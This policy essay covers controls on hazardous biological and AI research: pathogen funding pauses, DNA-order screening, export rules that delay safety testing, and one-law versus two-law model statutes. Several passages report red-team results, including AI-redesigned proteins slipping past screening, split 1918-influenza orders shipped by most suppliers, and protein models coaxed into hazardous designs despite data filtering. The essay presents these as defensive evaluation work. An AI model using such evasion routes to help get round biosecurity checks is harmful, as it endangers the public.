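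In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were hampering the development of treatments and diagnostics (ASM 2025). Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so even a modest delay to a useful drug could lead to many deaths. But the suspended projects were mostly basic science, years away from any drug, and nobody has published an estimate of the harm done by the halt.

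An outcome-based rule can also stop work that few people had thought dangerous. The 2014 pause affected a small group of specialists, while the 2025 order applied to any agent and stopped a good deal of such work.

### Objections to the 2026 policy, and the government's answer

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, has argued for years for stricter controls on this research, but told *Science* that the possible ways of implementing the July 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted by SEJ). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought officials intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious disease. Gronvall also pointed out that scientists often can't predict an experiment's result.

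Neither Lipsitch nor Gronvall objects to every new rule. When the previous policy appeared in May 2024, Lipsitch gave it an A minus and Gronvall was largely positive (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). That makes their doubts about its successor more persuasive.

The most detailed complaint came from ASM (2026), which supports strong oversight but considers the definitions broad, the line between dangerous and "potential" dangerous research ambiguous, and the penalties high. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

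Lipsitch's complaint is consistent, because a vague rule can easily be too strict and too lax at once. A cautious scientist may drop a harmless project for fear of losing five years of funding, while a careless one may decide that the definition doesn't apply and sign the form. The rule would then mostly deter scientists who were already careful.

The government's main answer is that the old system failed because agencies judged their own projects. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) presents the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, with independent assessments and strong enforcement. Bhattacharya, who directs NIH, also wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work. This is a good answer to people concerned about how NIH handled the Wuhan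 grants, but it does not address the complaint about vague definitions. ASM speaks for scientists whose grants are at stake, Bhattacharya was defending his own government's policy, and neither has produced figures.

*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024, where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the 2024 policy. Most supported its aims, but several feared the rules would produce paperwork without reducing risk. One wondered whether the words "alter the host range" meant reviewing every *E. coli* experiment on campus, and another asked if anyone would measure whether the rules worked.

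One participant also predicted that lead researchers would "become wordsmiths" and describe their work so that it escaped review. This person's job is to detect such relabelling, so the prediction deserves some weight. But the workshop took place before the policy was due to start, and Trump's order then superseded the policy, so nobody could test the prediction.

### Does the work move elsewhere?

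A rule that binds only public grantees may simply move dangerous work to private laboratories or other countries. Participants at the workshop feared this, and Gillum and colleagues repeat the warning in their conclusion, but they don't identify a project that moved. Kawaoka's plans in 2017 suggest that at least some experiments waited for funding to resume. High-containment laboratories are expensive and take years to build, so a virologist can't easily take an experiment abroad.

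Work can fall outside a funding rule without moving elsewhere if the institution pays for it itself. In 2022 scientists at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. NIH asked why it had not heard about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and that federal grants had only supported the tools. Nothing suggests that the scientists chose this funding to avoid review, but an institution that wanted to avoid review could do the same.

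The best measurements of displacement come from stem cell research. In 2001 President Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Privately funded work remained legal. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that American output in the field then fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in the first two or three years. Output later recovered as scientists at elite universities and Americans with foreign partners found other ways to continue. Dangerous virology needs more expensive facilities than stem cell research, so its displacement would probably be slower.

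New laboratories may be a bigger problem than relocated ones. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the number of "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories, who mean no harm but work outside normal safety rules. Many will never apply for a federal grant, so the threat of losing one won't affect them.

### Screening DNA orders

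The same gap appears in the new American rules on synthetic DNA. The White House issued them on 5 November 2026, and they take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how they work. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
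- check who the customer is;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. A machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Grantees who break the rules face much the same penalties as under the July 2026 policy.

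Privately funded buyers face none of this. A supplier with both kinds of customer may screen everybody, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Some suppliers already avoid screening, citing high costs, technical limits and complexity in interviews for *Generative AI for Biosciences* (Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025). In the molecule-design example, a customer with private money could take a dangerous design to the least careful supplier. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two pending bills and apply screening to every sale. This would cover privately funded purchases in the United States, but not abroad.

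Outsiders can test screening, unlike most research controls. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two such tests. In one, researchers used AI to redesign proteins of concern, and the screening software missed many of the new versions. Detection rose substantially after the developers improved the software. In the other, a team at MIT split the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, a controlled pathogen, into fragments and ordered them from 38 companies, 36 of which shipped fragments.

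These results show which orders get through, so suppliers know what to fix. They don't show how many attacks screening has prevented, and perhaps nobody has yet tried to order a pandemic virus for an attack. Under the new rules, NIST will run similar tests itself. If it publishes the results, officials will have better evidence about DNA screening than they have ever had about reviews of proposed experiments.

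### When export rules slow down safety tests

Controls can also hinder other safety measures. AI companies test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, and many of the specialists who do this are foreign nationals. American export law treats giving controlled information to a foreigner as an export, even if both people are in the United States. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) point out in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that getting a licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay its release, use only American testers, or risk breaking the law.

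How serious this is depends on what the testers handle. The Commerce Department's rules let companies share much of the relevant biology with people from the 43 members of the Australia Group without a licence. The State Department's rules, which cover information about agents designed or modified for military use, are much stricter. Their exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia don't apply to this information. Exemptions for published material seldom help either, since a company's test results are normally confidential.

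Another rule forbids Americans from helping to develop biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel think an honest tester who gets a model to describe such a weapon does not break this rule, but the Commerce Department had not said so.

In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation. This is evidence of a real obstacle, but OpenAI had an interest in lighter rules, and nobody has counted the tests that companies delayed or narrowed. Export law may even encourage testing, because a company could be responsible for an illegal export if a model it releases gives controlled information to foreign users. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend clear guidance and a narrow exception for approved testers, with audits and record-keeping, rather than weaker controls in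 general. This seems right, because the problem is the delay rather than the secrecy.

### What 130 specialists think

Advocates of new rules often cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues, in which 76% of participants called AI misuse in biology urgent and 74% wanted clearer governance standards. They interviewed 43 people from industry, 41 academics, 29 government staff and 17 people from policy organisations for 30 to 60 minutes each.

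In the policy group, 94% considered misuse urgent, compared with 83% of the academics. Those percentages imply about 68% for industry and government together. The interviewers also asked people what risks they anticipated and what gaps they saw, which encourages them to name some. Some companies in the sample sell screening technology and would gain from stricter rules.

Zhang and colleagues appear to have reversed one of their findings. They write that 91.8% of those who considered misuse urgent also thought current screening inadequate, which can't be right because only 47% of the whole sample thought screening inadequate. Their counts show instead that 56 of the 61 people who thought screening inadequate also considered misuse urgent. The headline percentages are still valid, but they measure only opinion.

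Other specialists disagree. Virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* hesitated to accept that AI could design worse pathogens, because nature is already very good at it and scientists can't routinely do it themselves.

Experiments on whether AI helps novices with biological tasks have produced mixed results. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to AI models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In another study, which tested biological tasks done at a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The laboratory study used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones are now available. If AI helps mainly with design, physical DNA is a good point at which to apply a check, but that could change as robots take over more laboratory work.

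### When earlier limits held

Governments have tried to restrict whole fields of research before. The United States classed encryption as a munition in the 1950s, which limited what companies could export and what academics could share with foreigners. Secrecy did not stop other people from having the same ideas. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the work secret, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently published the idea in California in 1976.

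Export limits lasted longer than secrecy, and American companies sold weakened encryption abroad well into the 1990s. But Phil Zimmermann released a free, strong encryption program in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000, before the Supreme Court had considered the question. The controls probably helped intelligence agencies for some years. They also left many websites vulnerable long afterward, because programmers had never removed the old export-grade encryption and, as researchers found in 2015, attackers could make the sites fall back on it.

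Keeping nuclear weapon designs secret was similarly difficult. Spies gave the American bomb design to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design within three years.

Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and fairly easy to find. International inspectors can also measure the material. These controls are not the only reason the number is low, because many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally's. Still, limits on scarce materials worked much better than limits on knowledge.

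Small research communities have also managed to pause their work. In January 2012 the leading H5N1 researchers agreed to halt their transmission experiments for 60 days, and the halt lasted about a year. Few laboratories could do the work, and everyone knew which ones they were.

In advanced AI, chips resemble enriched uranium, but a better algorithm or a published model is more like Zimmermann's program because anyone can copy it. Biology falls between the two. Screening orders at DNA suppliers is a useful check, but it will weaken if benchtop DNA synthesizers become common and their makers don't build in screening.

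### Counting accidents as well as paperwork

Officials don't know whether the controls reduce dangerous accidents or attacks, although they know how many grants they suspended and will know from 2027 how many suppliers have certificates. During the 2014 pause, NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of the disputed experiments. Its analysts could compare one kind of experiment with another, but they found the data on human error in biology laboratories too poor to predict how often accidents would infect people. Without that baseline, nobody can show that a rule has made such infections less frequent.

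Pandemics are too rare to show whether a rule reduces risk, but spills, infections and near misses happen often enough to count. GovAI proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology, which could show whether accident rates change after a new rule. The registry would need to protect people who report. Under the July 2026 policy, a whole university can lose its funding over one researcher's violation, so a fall in reported accidents might only mean that staff had stopped reporting them.

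Safeguards on AI models are easier to test directly. Zhang and colleagues cite a project in which testers got protein models, including ESM3, to produce hazardous proteins in up to 70% of attempts, even though ESM3's developers had filtered its training data. The result is disappointing for the filter, but it gives developers a baseline for measuring improvements.

Any harm the controls do to research also needs measuring, and NIH already has the information to start. In 2025 its staff drew up a shorter list of projects to suspend before Memoli overruled them, so the agency knows which of the suspended projects its specialists considered safe. It could compare the laboratories running those projects with similar ones that kept their grants, looking at each group's papers, staffing and clinical work. If the suspended laboratories fell far behind, the gap would show how much was lost by halting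 work that the specialists would have allowed to continue.

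## One law or two: model laws for research and technology

Better data on accidents and delayed research would help legislators decide how strict to make the controls. They would still have to choose between one statute that covers everything from the first experiment to the finished service and separate laws for research and technology. They can adopt or adapt model laws published by scholars, campaigners and official commissions.

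### How model laws are drafted and adopted

The best-known American drafting body is the Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint. A committee writes a draft, the full commission debates it line by line at two or more annual meetings, and the state delegations vote on it. Each state legislature then decides whether to enact the text and can rewrite it first. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, produces model laws for countries in a similar way.

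Careful drafting does not guarantee adoption. Nearly every state has enacted most of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the commission co-wrote, but only Virginia and Maryland passed the commission's 1999 act on software licences. Several other states passed laws to protect their residents from it.

Most model laws on AI come from smaller groups that follow no such procedure. Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto (2026) wrote their *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* for an EU-funded programme, with a disclaimer that the text reflects only their own opinions. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a single federal agency to oversee both the development and deployment of advanced AI. The *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* from ALEC, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses,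 has a very different outlook and opens by describing AI as "the next great tool for human flourishing".

Nobody appears to have published a matched pair of model laws, one for research and one for technology. The nearest thing is a legal analysis, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which suggests that the US government use "two paired tools": approval before developers release advanced models, and classification, or official secrecy, for dangerous AI research. The paper contains no statutory text and presents the tools as examples rather than preferred policies. Scher also worked on MIRI's proposed superintelligence agreement.

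### One statute for AI in China

The fullest draft of a single law comes from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation of the group's first version, which applies to the research and development, provision and use of AI. A National AI Office would keep a "negative list" of risky products and services. Developing or providing anything on the list would require a permit, while other work would require only a filing.

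Under Article 29, each permit has a stated scope and duration. The holder must apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new kinds of user change the risks. Developers and providers must also warn each other about security incidents. If the fault arose during research, the developers must tell every other provider and suspend the product until they fix it. Few of the research controls now in force provide for warnings in both directions.

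The drawback is the burden on small research groups. Applicants for a permit need a quality management system, an emergency plan, suitable premises and a Chinese citizen in charge, even if they don't plan to sell anything. The office would normally decide within 45 days of accepting an application. Although that is quick for a company, it is slow for a doctoral student who wants to try an idea.

The latest version appears to be *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, from June 2025. It keeps the negative list and describes ethical review throughout a system's life, protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbor" from some liability for generative AI. Zhang and Yang's rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, also covers developers, providers and users in one law. Neither is an official bill. According to The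 Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, China's legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has not published a draft.

### A product law that reaches back into research

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for American states, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill designates "frontier" AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, who must pay for harm if a model is defective. As a template, it leaves the name of the state blank and puts the computing threshold in one definition in square brackets so that legislators can change it.

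The bill has no research exemption. It also counts anyone who uses a model for their own purposes as a deployer, so a company could be liable for harm from internal use. A court would examine how the developer tested the model before release and whether it tested again after retraining. Developers would have to keep records of this testing for at least six years, and if they couldn't produce them, the court could assume the missing evidence was unfavourable.

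This gives researchers a reason to test and document their work even though no official reviews it beforehand. But the bill applies only after someone has been harmed. The threat of damages is least useful against the worst risks, such as a pandemic, because they would cost far more than any developer could pay.

### Separate licences under one regulator in Britain

Britain's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* is one statute with separate licences for fertility treatment, storage and research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) grants all of them, but under Schedule 2, a treatment licence cannot also authorise research. In the original text, a research licence could cover only one project, and the HFEA had to be satisfied that the project needed embryos.

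The section on *Licence conditions* also says that once researchers have taken an embryo for a project, nobody may keep it or use it for anything except research. A clinic therefore can't present a leftover research embryo as part of a patient's treatment. Legislators could not easily copy this rule for software, because a university can keep one copy of a model for research while a company sells access to another.

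A technique can still move from research to treatment, but only after further decisions. Scientists in Newcastle developed mitochondrial donation, which uses part of a donor's egg to prevent an inherited disease. Parliament authorised it for treatment in 2015, HFEA licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017, and in 2025 the team reported the births of eight children. HFEA approves each patient separately. That pace suits a procedure for a few families a year, but an AI company would have replaced its model many times in those ten years.

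Under standard conditions from HFEA (2022), a research laboratory that supplies eggs, sperm or embryos to another licence holder must also pass on whatever information the regulator specifies.

### China's two-stage rules for new medical techniques

China has applied a similar idea to new medical techniques that act on human cells or molecules, such as some gene and cell therapies. China's State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), known as Order 818, took effect on 1 May 2026. It covers both research on patients and routine treatment, in sequence:

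1. Laboratory and animal studies must first show that the technique is safe and effective.
2. The hospital's academic and ethics committees review the clinical study. If they approve it, the hospital files it with the national health department within five working days.
3. The hospital reports regularly during the study and again at the end, with a recommendation on wider use. It keeps the records for 30 years, or permanently if the research involves offspring.
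4. The sponsor applies for approval to offer the treatment routinely and submits the research records. Outside specialists assess them before the department decides.
5. The department reassesses the technique if scientific understanding changes or serious problems appear, and hospitals must stop using it in the meantime.

The regulation links research and routine use well, because officials judge routine use on the same records that they could inspect during the research. It also makes it less profitable to falsely label treatment as research, because hospitals may charge patients for an approved treatment but not for taking part in a study. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reported that draft rules under the order aimed to close loopholes that had let some institutions profit from experimental treatment.

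Joining research to application still left a boundary between techniques and medical products, because trials for drugs and medical devices follow separate laws. Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026) explains that companies can now sell certain advanced therapies without ordinary drug registration, so they have a reason to describe a cell therapy as a technique and not a drug. In their history of the two tracks, the lawyers Gu, Zheng and colleagues note that technology rules lagged while officials kept refining the drug rules.

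The order requires the health department and the drug regulator to write principles for distinguishing the categories. Cisema's *China Issues Landmark Regulation on Biomedical New Technologies* dates the health authority's guiding principles to 30 April 2026, the day before the order took effect. The approval procedure has its own set of rules, with 26 articles, according to LexisNexis China's *NHC Issues the Work Rules for the Approval of Clinical Translational Application* (2026). Both the principles and the procedure are too new to have much of a track record.

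The EU's laws on genetically modified organisms are closer to a true pair. One directive covers contained work with modified micro-organisms, and another covers releases into the environment, with separate parts for field trials and commercial products. Developers are supposed to reduce containment step by step, as the results of each stage justify the next. But the definitions don't match, because the contained-use directive applies only to micro-organisms. Each country therefore decides how to regulate a modified mouse or plant in a laboratory.

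### The university and its spin-out under three designs

Suppose the research reviewers require the university's molecule-design model to refuse to design toxins. The university then licenses the model to the spin-out company, which later retrains it on customers' data. Legislators could cover this with one law, two independent laws, or two laws joined by a clause that sets when research duties pass to the product law and which research duties continue.

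| | Single statute | Independent laws | Linked laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notifies | The university applies for a research permit and the company for a new one before selling access | The university tells the research regulator; the company tells the product regulator if the product law covers it | The university tells both regulators about the licence and sends them the research record |
| The toxin condition | Continues if the regulator writes it into the company's permit | Lapses unless the university puts it in the contract | Binds the company until the product regulator replaces or lifts it |
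| Retraining | Needs a new permit if the risks change | Depends on the product law | The company retests the model and reports the results |
| Where relabelling could succeed | Describing the model as something that needs no permit | Choosing whichever of the two labels carries fewer duties | Delaying or disguising the handover |

Under a single statute like the Chinese draft, the university would gain nothing by calling the model a product instead of research, since both need a permit. It would have a better chance arguing that the model isn't on the list. If the list named "toxin design tools", the laboratory could describe its model as general protein software that is also good at designing toxins. The permit rule also refers to "products and services", so the university might argue that it was building neither. If legislators later gave academics a lighter permit to reduce their paperwork,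 the statute would again treat research and products differently.

Two independent laws would leave the spin-out's legal position much as it is today. The university could write the toxin condition into its licence, but only the university could enforce it, and it might be reluctant to sue a company in which it owned shares. The product law might not apply. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for instance, covers only models that work in at least two domains of human thought, which probably excludes software that just designs molecules.

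But if the model did qualify, the bill would give the university good reason to supervise the company, because the university would count as a manufacturer and could share liability for the whole harm. Universities usually require licensees to cover such losses, but the bill would make those agreements unenforceable. A careful university would therefore inspect the company's safeguards before licensing anything, and a nervous one might refuse to license even a safe model.

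Linked laws would regulate the handover. The company could not open access until it had received the research record and the product regulator had acknowledged it. The company would have to maintain the toxin refusals and, after retraining, show that they still worked. The product regulator could ask the research reviewers why they had imposed the condition.

A determined team could still get round this. The company might call its first hundred customers "evaluators", or the university might hand over its training data and code instead of the finished model so that the company could train a "new" one. A linking clause should therefore cover anything that lets the recipient reproduce the capability at a small fraction of the original cost. It couldn't cover scientists who resign and rebuild the model from memory, and a law that tried to would stop people from changing jobs.

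### What a linked pair needs

A basic linking clause could be short: "Before the first real use, transfer or publication of a covered system, its holder shall send the research record to the product regulator. Each safety condition continues to bind every later holder until that regulator replaces or lifts it." Most of the difficulty is in the provisions around it.

Both laws need the same definitions, preferably in one shared schedule. Existing texts define deployment differently. The Future of Life Institute's bill includes a company's own use of a model, whereas California's SB 53 requires that someone outside the company have access. If a research law ended at the first real use and a product law began at the first outside customer, neither would cover a model while staff used it internally for six months. Some overlap is safer than a gap, provided that one regulator can accept the other's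 tests.

The handover should happen at the earliest of three events: real use, including use by the developer's staff; transfer to another organisation; or publication of the weights. Publication needs advance notice because nobody can reverse it. A regulator can check whether each of these events has happened. A trigger based on a change of purpose would bring back the problem of the melanoma detector, whose developers changed their minds halfway through.

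A substance-over-label clause would let regulators apply the law to what people do instead of what they call it, using the tests for genuine research that courts and agencies have already developed. Since 2013, British tax officials have been able to cancel the tax advantage of an abusive arrangement, but only after consulting an independent panel, and only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. A similar clause could catch a company that split one launch into twenty small "trials", while the high standard and the panel would protect a laboratory that had merely organised its work unusually.

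Honest researchers also need an automatic safe harbour. Work below a stated level of hazard could go ahead with ordinary records and no permit, and scientists could publish it normally. The protection should also cover researchers who unexpectedly produce something dangerous, stop and report it promptly, much as under ControlAI's self-reporting scheme. The safe harbour would end when the technology is handed over to users, so a company could not keep it by calling its paying users research partners.

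The shared record should contain the test results, the reviewers' conditions and reasons, a description of the training data and a list of who holds copies. Order 818 and HFEA's licence conditions show that regulators can require this kind of continuity. But a record of how testers got the molecule-design model to produce a toxin would be dangerous. Regulators should see the full record, while the company might receive only what it needs to maintain the safeguards.

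Finally, someone has to decide disputed cases quickly. When a product combines a drug with a device, a company can ask the FDA which part of the agency will take the lead, and if the FDA doesn't answer within 60 days, the company's own proposal stands. That default would be risky for a dangerous AI model. Legislators could instead apply the stricter duties until the regulators decide, and provide for a short deadline and a right of appeal.

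### Free speech and the freedom of research

American legislators have a strong constitutional reason to treat research and release differently. Mark and Scher base their analysis on the First Amendment's protection of speech, especially its presumption against prior restraints, government bans that apply before anyone speaks or publishes.

| | Classifying AI research | Approving AI releases |
|---|---|---|
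| What the government restricts | Publication of findings | Access to models and publication of weights, and possibly training |
| How courts would probably see it | A classic prior restraint | An administrative prior restraint, if it restricts speech at all |
| What the government would need | Proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" | Clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and the burden of justifying a refusal |
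| Prospects | Presumed unconstitutional | Probably lawful if Congress designs it well |

The government has rarely met the standard for classifying research. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another paper published much of the same information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. Even that case concerned a weapon whose effects were well known. In September 2025, Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for blocking publication because of a speculative risk, however grave.

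They expect courts to protect training algorithms, because people write them to be read and discussed. They think model weights get less protection, because weights are trillions of numbers that serve as instructions to a machine and mean nothing to a human reader. The distinction is sensible, but it rests partly on the 1999 appeal ruling in the California encryption case. The court later withdrew that ruling, so the question remains open.

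Release approval could also be challenged on free-speech grounds. Most safety tests for language models examine text, so a judge might decide that the government was regulating what text a model may produce. The rule would then have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid even training terrorist groups in the law. They think rules against help with biological weapons would be more likely to survive a challenge than rules against loss of control over AI.

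A research law can still regulate dangerous experiments, because growing an enhanced virus is conduct. The government can also attach conditions to its own grants, as it does under the July 2026 policy. The difficulty is greatest for privately funded computational work, where a scientist's program can be both the experiment and the explanation of it. The model research law should therefore control hazardous acts and access to hazardous data, and leave nearly all publication unregulated.

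A duty to hand over records is easier to defend because it doesn't silence anyone, but courts also limit compelled disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A duty limited to records of tests and safety conditions would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that required developers to give their opinions on disputed questions.

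These doctrines affect the choice between one law and two. With two linked laws, the product law could survive if a court struck down the research law. A severability clause, which keeps the rest of a statute in force when part of it is struck down, would give a single law some of the same protection. In either case, the product regulator needs its own power to demand safety evidence, or it would lose the research record if the research provisions were struck down. Mark and Scher also advise legislators to define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to proceed. For two linked laws, that means stating that permission to do research carries no right to sell the result.

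Other constitutions allow more regulation. Germany's Basic Law strongly protects the freedom of research, yet in 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld a genetic engineering law that put the locations of field trials on a public register and made researchers liable for contaminating neighbouring crops. The judges weighed scientific freedom against other constitutional interests. That approach would probably allow a handover duty, and even some research permits.

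### Expertise, federal powers and uneven adoption

A single regulator could pool the few officials who understand both AI and biology. One American agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, already regulates in stages, issuing a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. But a single agency may also end up with conflicting aims. The Chinese draft makes the National AI Office responsible for promoting AI as well as controlling it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had both jobs for nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, largely because critics thought promotion was weakening safety.

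Mark and Scher conclude that an American agency would need explicit authority from Congress, and they warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Delay is a problem whether there is one regulator or several, but a statute could reduce it by setting the duties itself and leaving only test methods and thresholds to the agency.

In a federation, one legislature may lack the power to write the whole law. Canada tried a single federal statute for fertility treatment and related research. In 2010 its Supreme Court struck down much of the licensing system because it regulated matters that belonged to the provinces, although bans, including one on human cloning, stayed in force. Two laws fit the United States better because the federal government controls research grants, while Tsalidis relies on the states' traditional powers over health and safety for the product bill.

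But linking a federal research law to a state product law would be awkward, because a state cannot order a federal agency to hand over its files. The duty to send the record would have to fall on the university. Congress could make this a condition of research grants, but that would not cover privately funded laboratories.

States will probably adopt the two laws unevenly, which would weaken the research law more than the product law. A research law normally covers only laboratories within its territory, but a product law can also cover companies elsewhere that have customers there. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for example, applies if the harm affects a state's residents or somebody used the model from within the state, wherever the developer is. If a university is in a state with no research law and its spin-out sells access in a state with a product law, the product regulator will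 receive no research record, so it should be able to require the company to produce equivalent evidence from scratch. This power would also give universities in states without a research law a practical reason to keep good records, since their spin-outs would otherwise have to repeat the tests.

### The best case for each

The best argument for one law is that AI developers often do research and deployment with the same model, on the same servers and sometimes on the same day. If two statutes divided this work, companies would dispute which one applied. With a single regulator, the people who approved the training run can see what the company later sells, and nobody gains by relabelling research as deployment or the reverse. This argument is strongest for a narrow class of very dangerous capabilities, where few laboratories would need permits and a missed handover between regulators could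 be disastrous. It is much weaker for AI in general, because a statute covering every stage of every project would burden thousands of harmless projects.

The best case for two laws is that research and products need different treatment even when the hazard is the same. Scientists need freedom to publish and change direction, while customers need somebody who remains responsible after the sale. Separate laws let each regulator use the relevant expertise, and a legislature can pass the product law without waiting for agreement on research. Without a clause linking them, however, two laws would mostly preserve the arrangement that lets safety conditions lapse when research is handed over for use as a product.

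Whether a country passes one law or two matters less than whether duties and information carry over when research becomes deployed technology. Britain's embryo law shows that a single act can keep research and treatment distinct, and Europe's rules on modified organisms show that two laws can apply in sequence. A single act with separate licences is probably simpler for a country with a unitary government and an existing specialist regulator. Two linked laws look more practical in the United States. The research law would cover only hazardous experiments and data, and the product law would apply from the first real use, including use by the developer's own staff.
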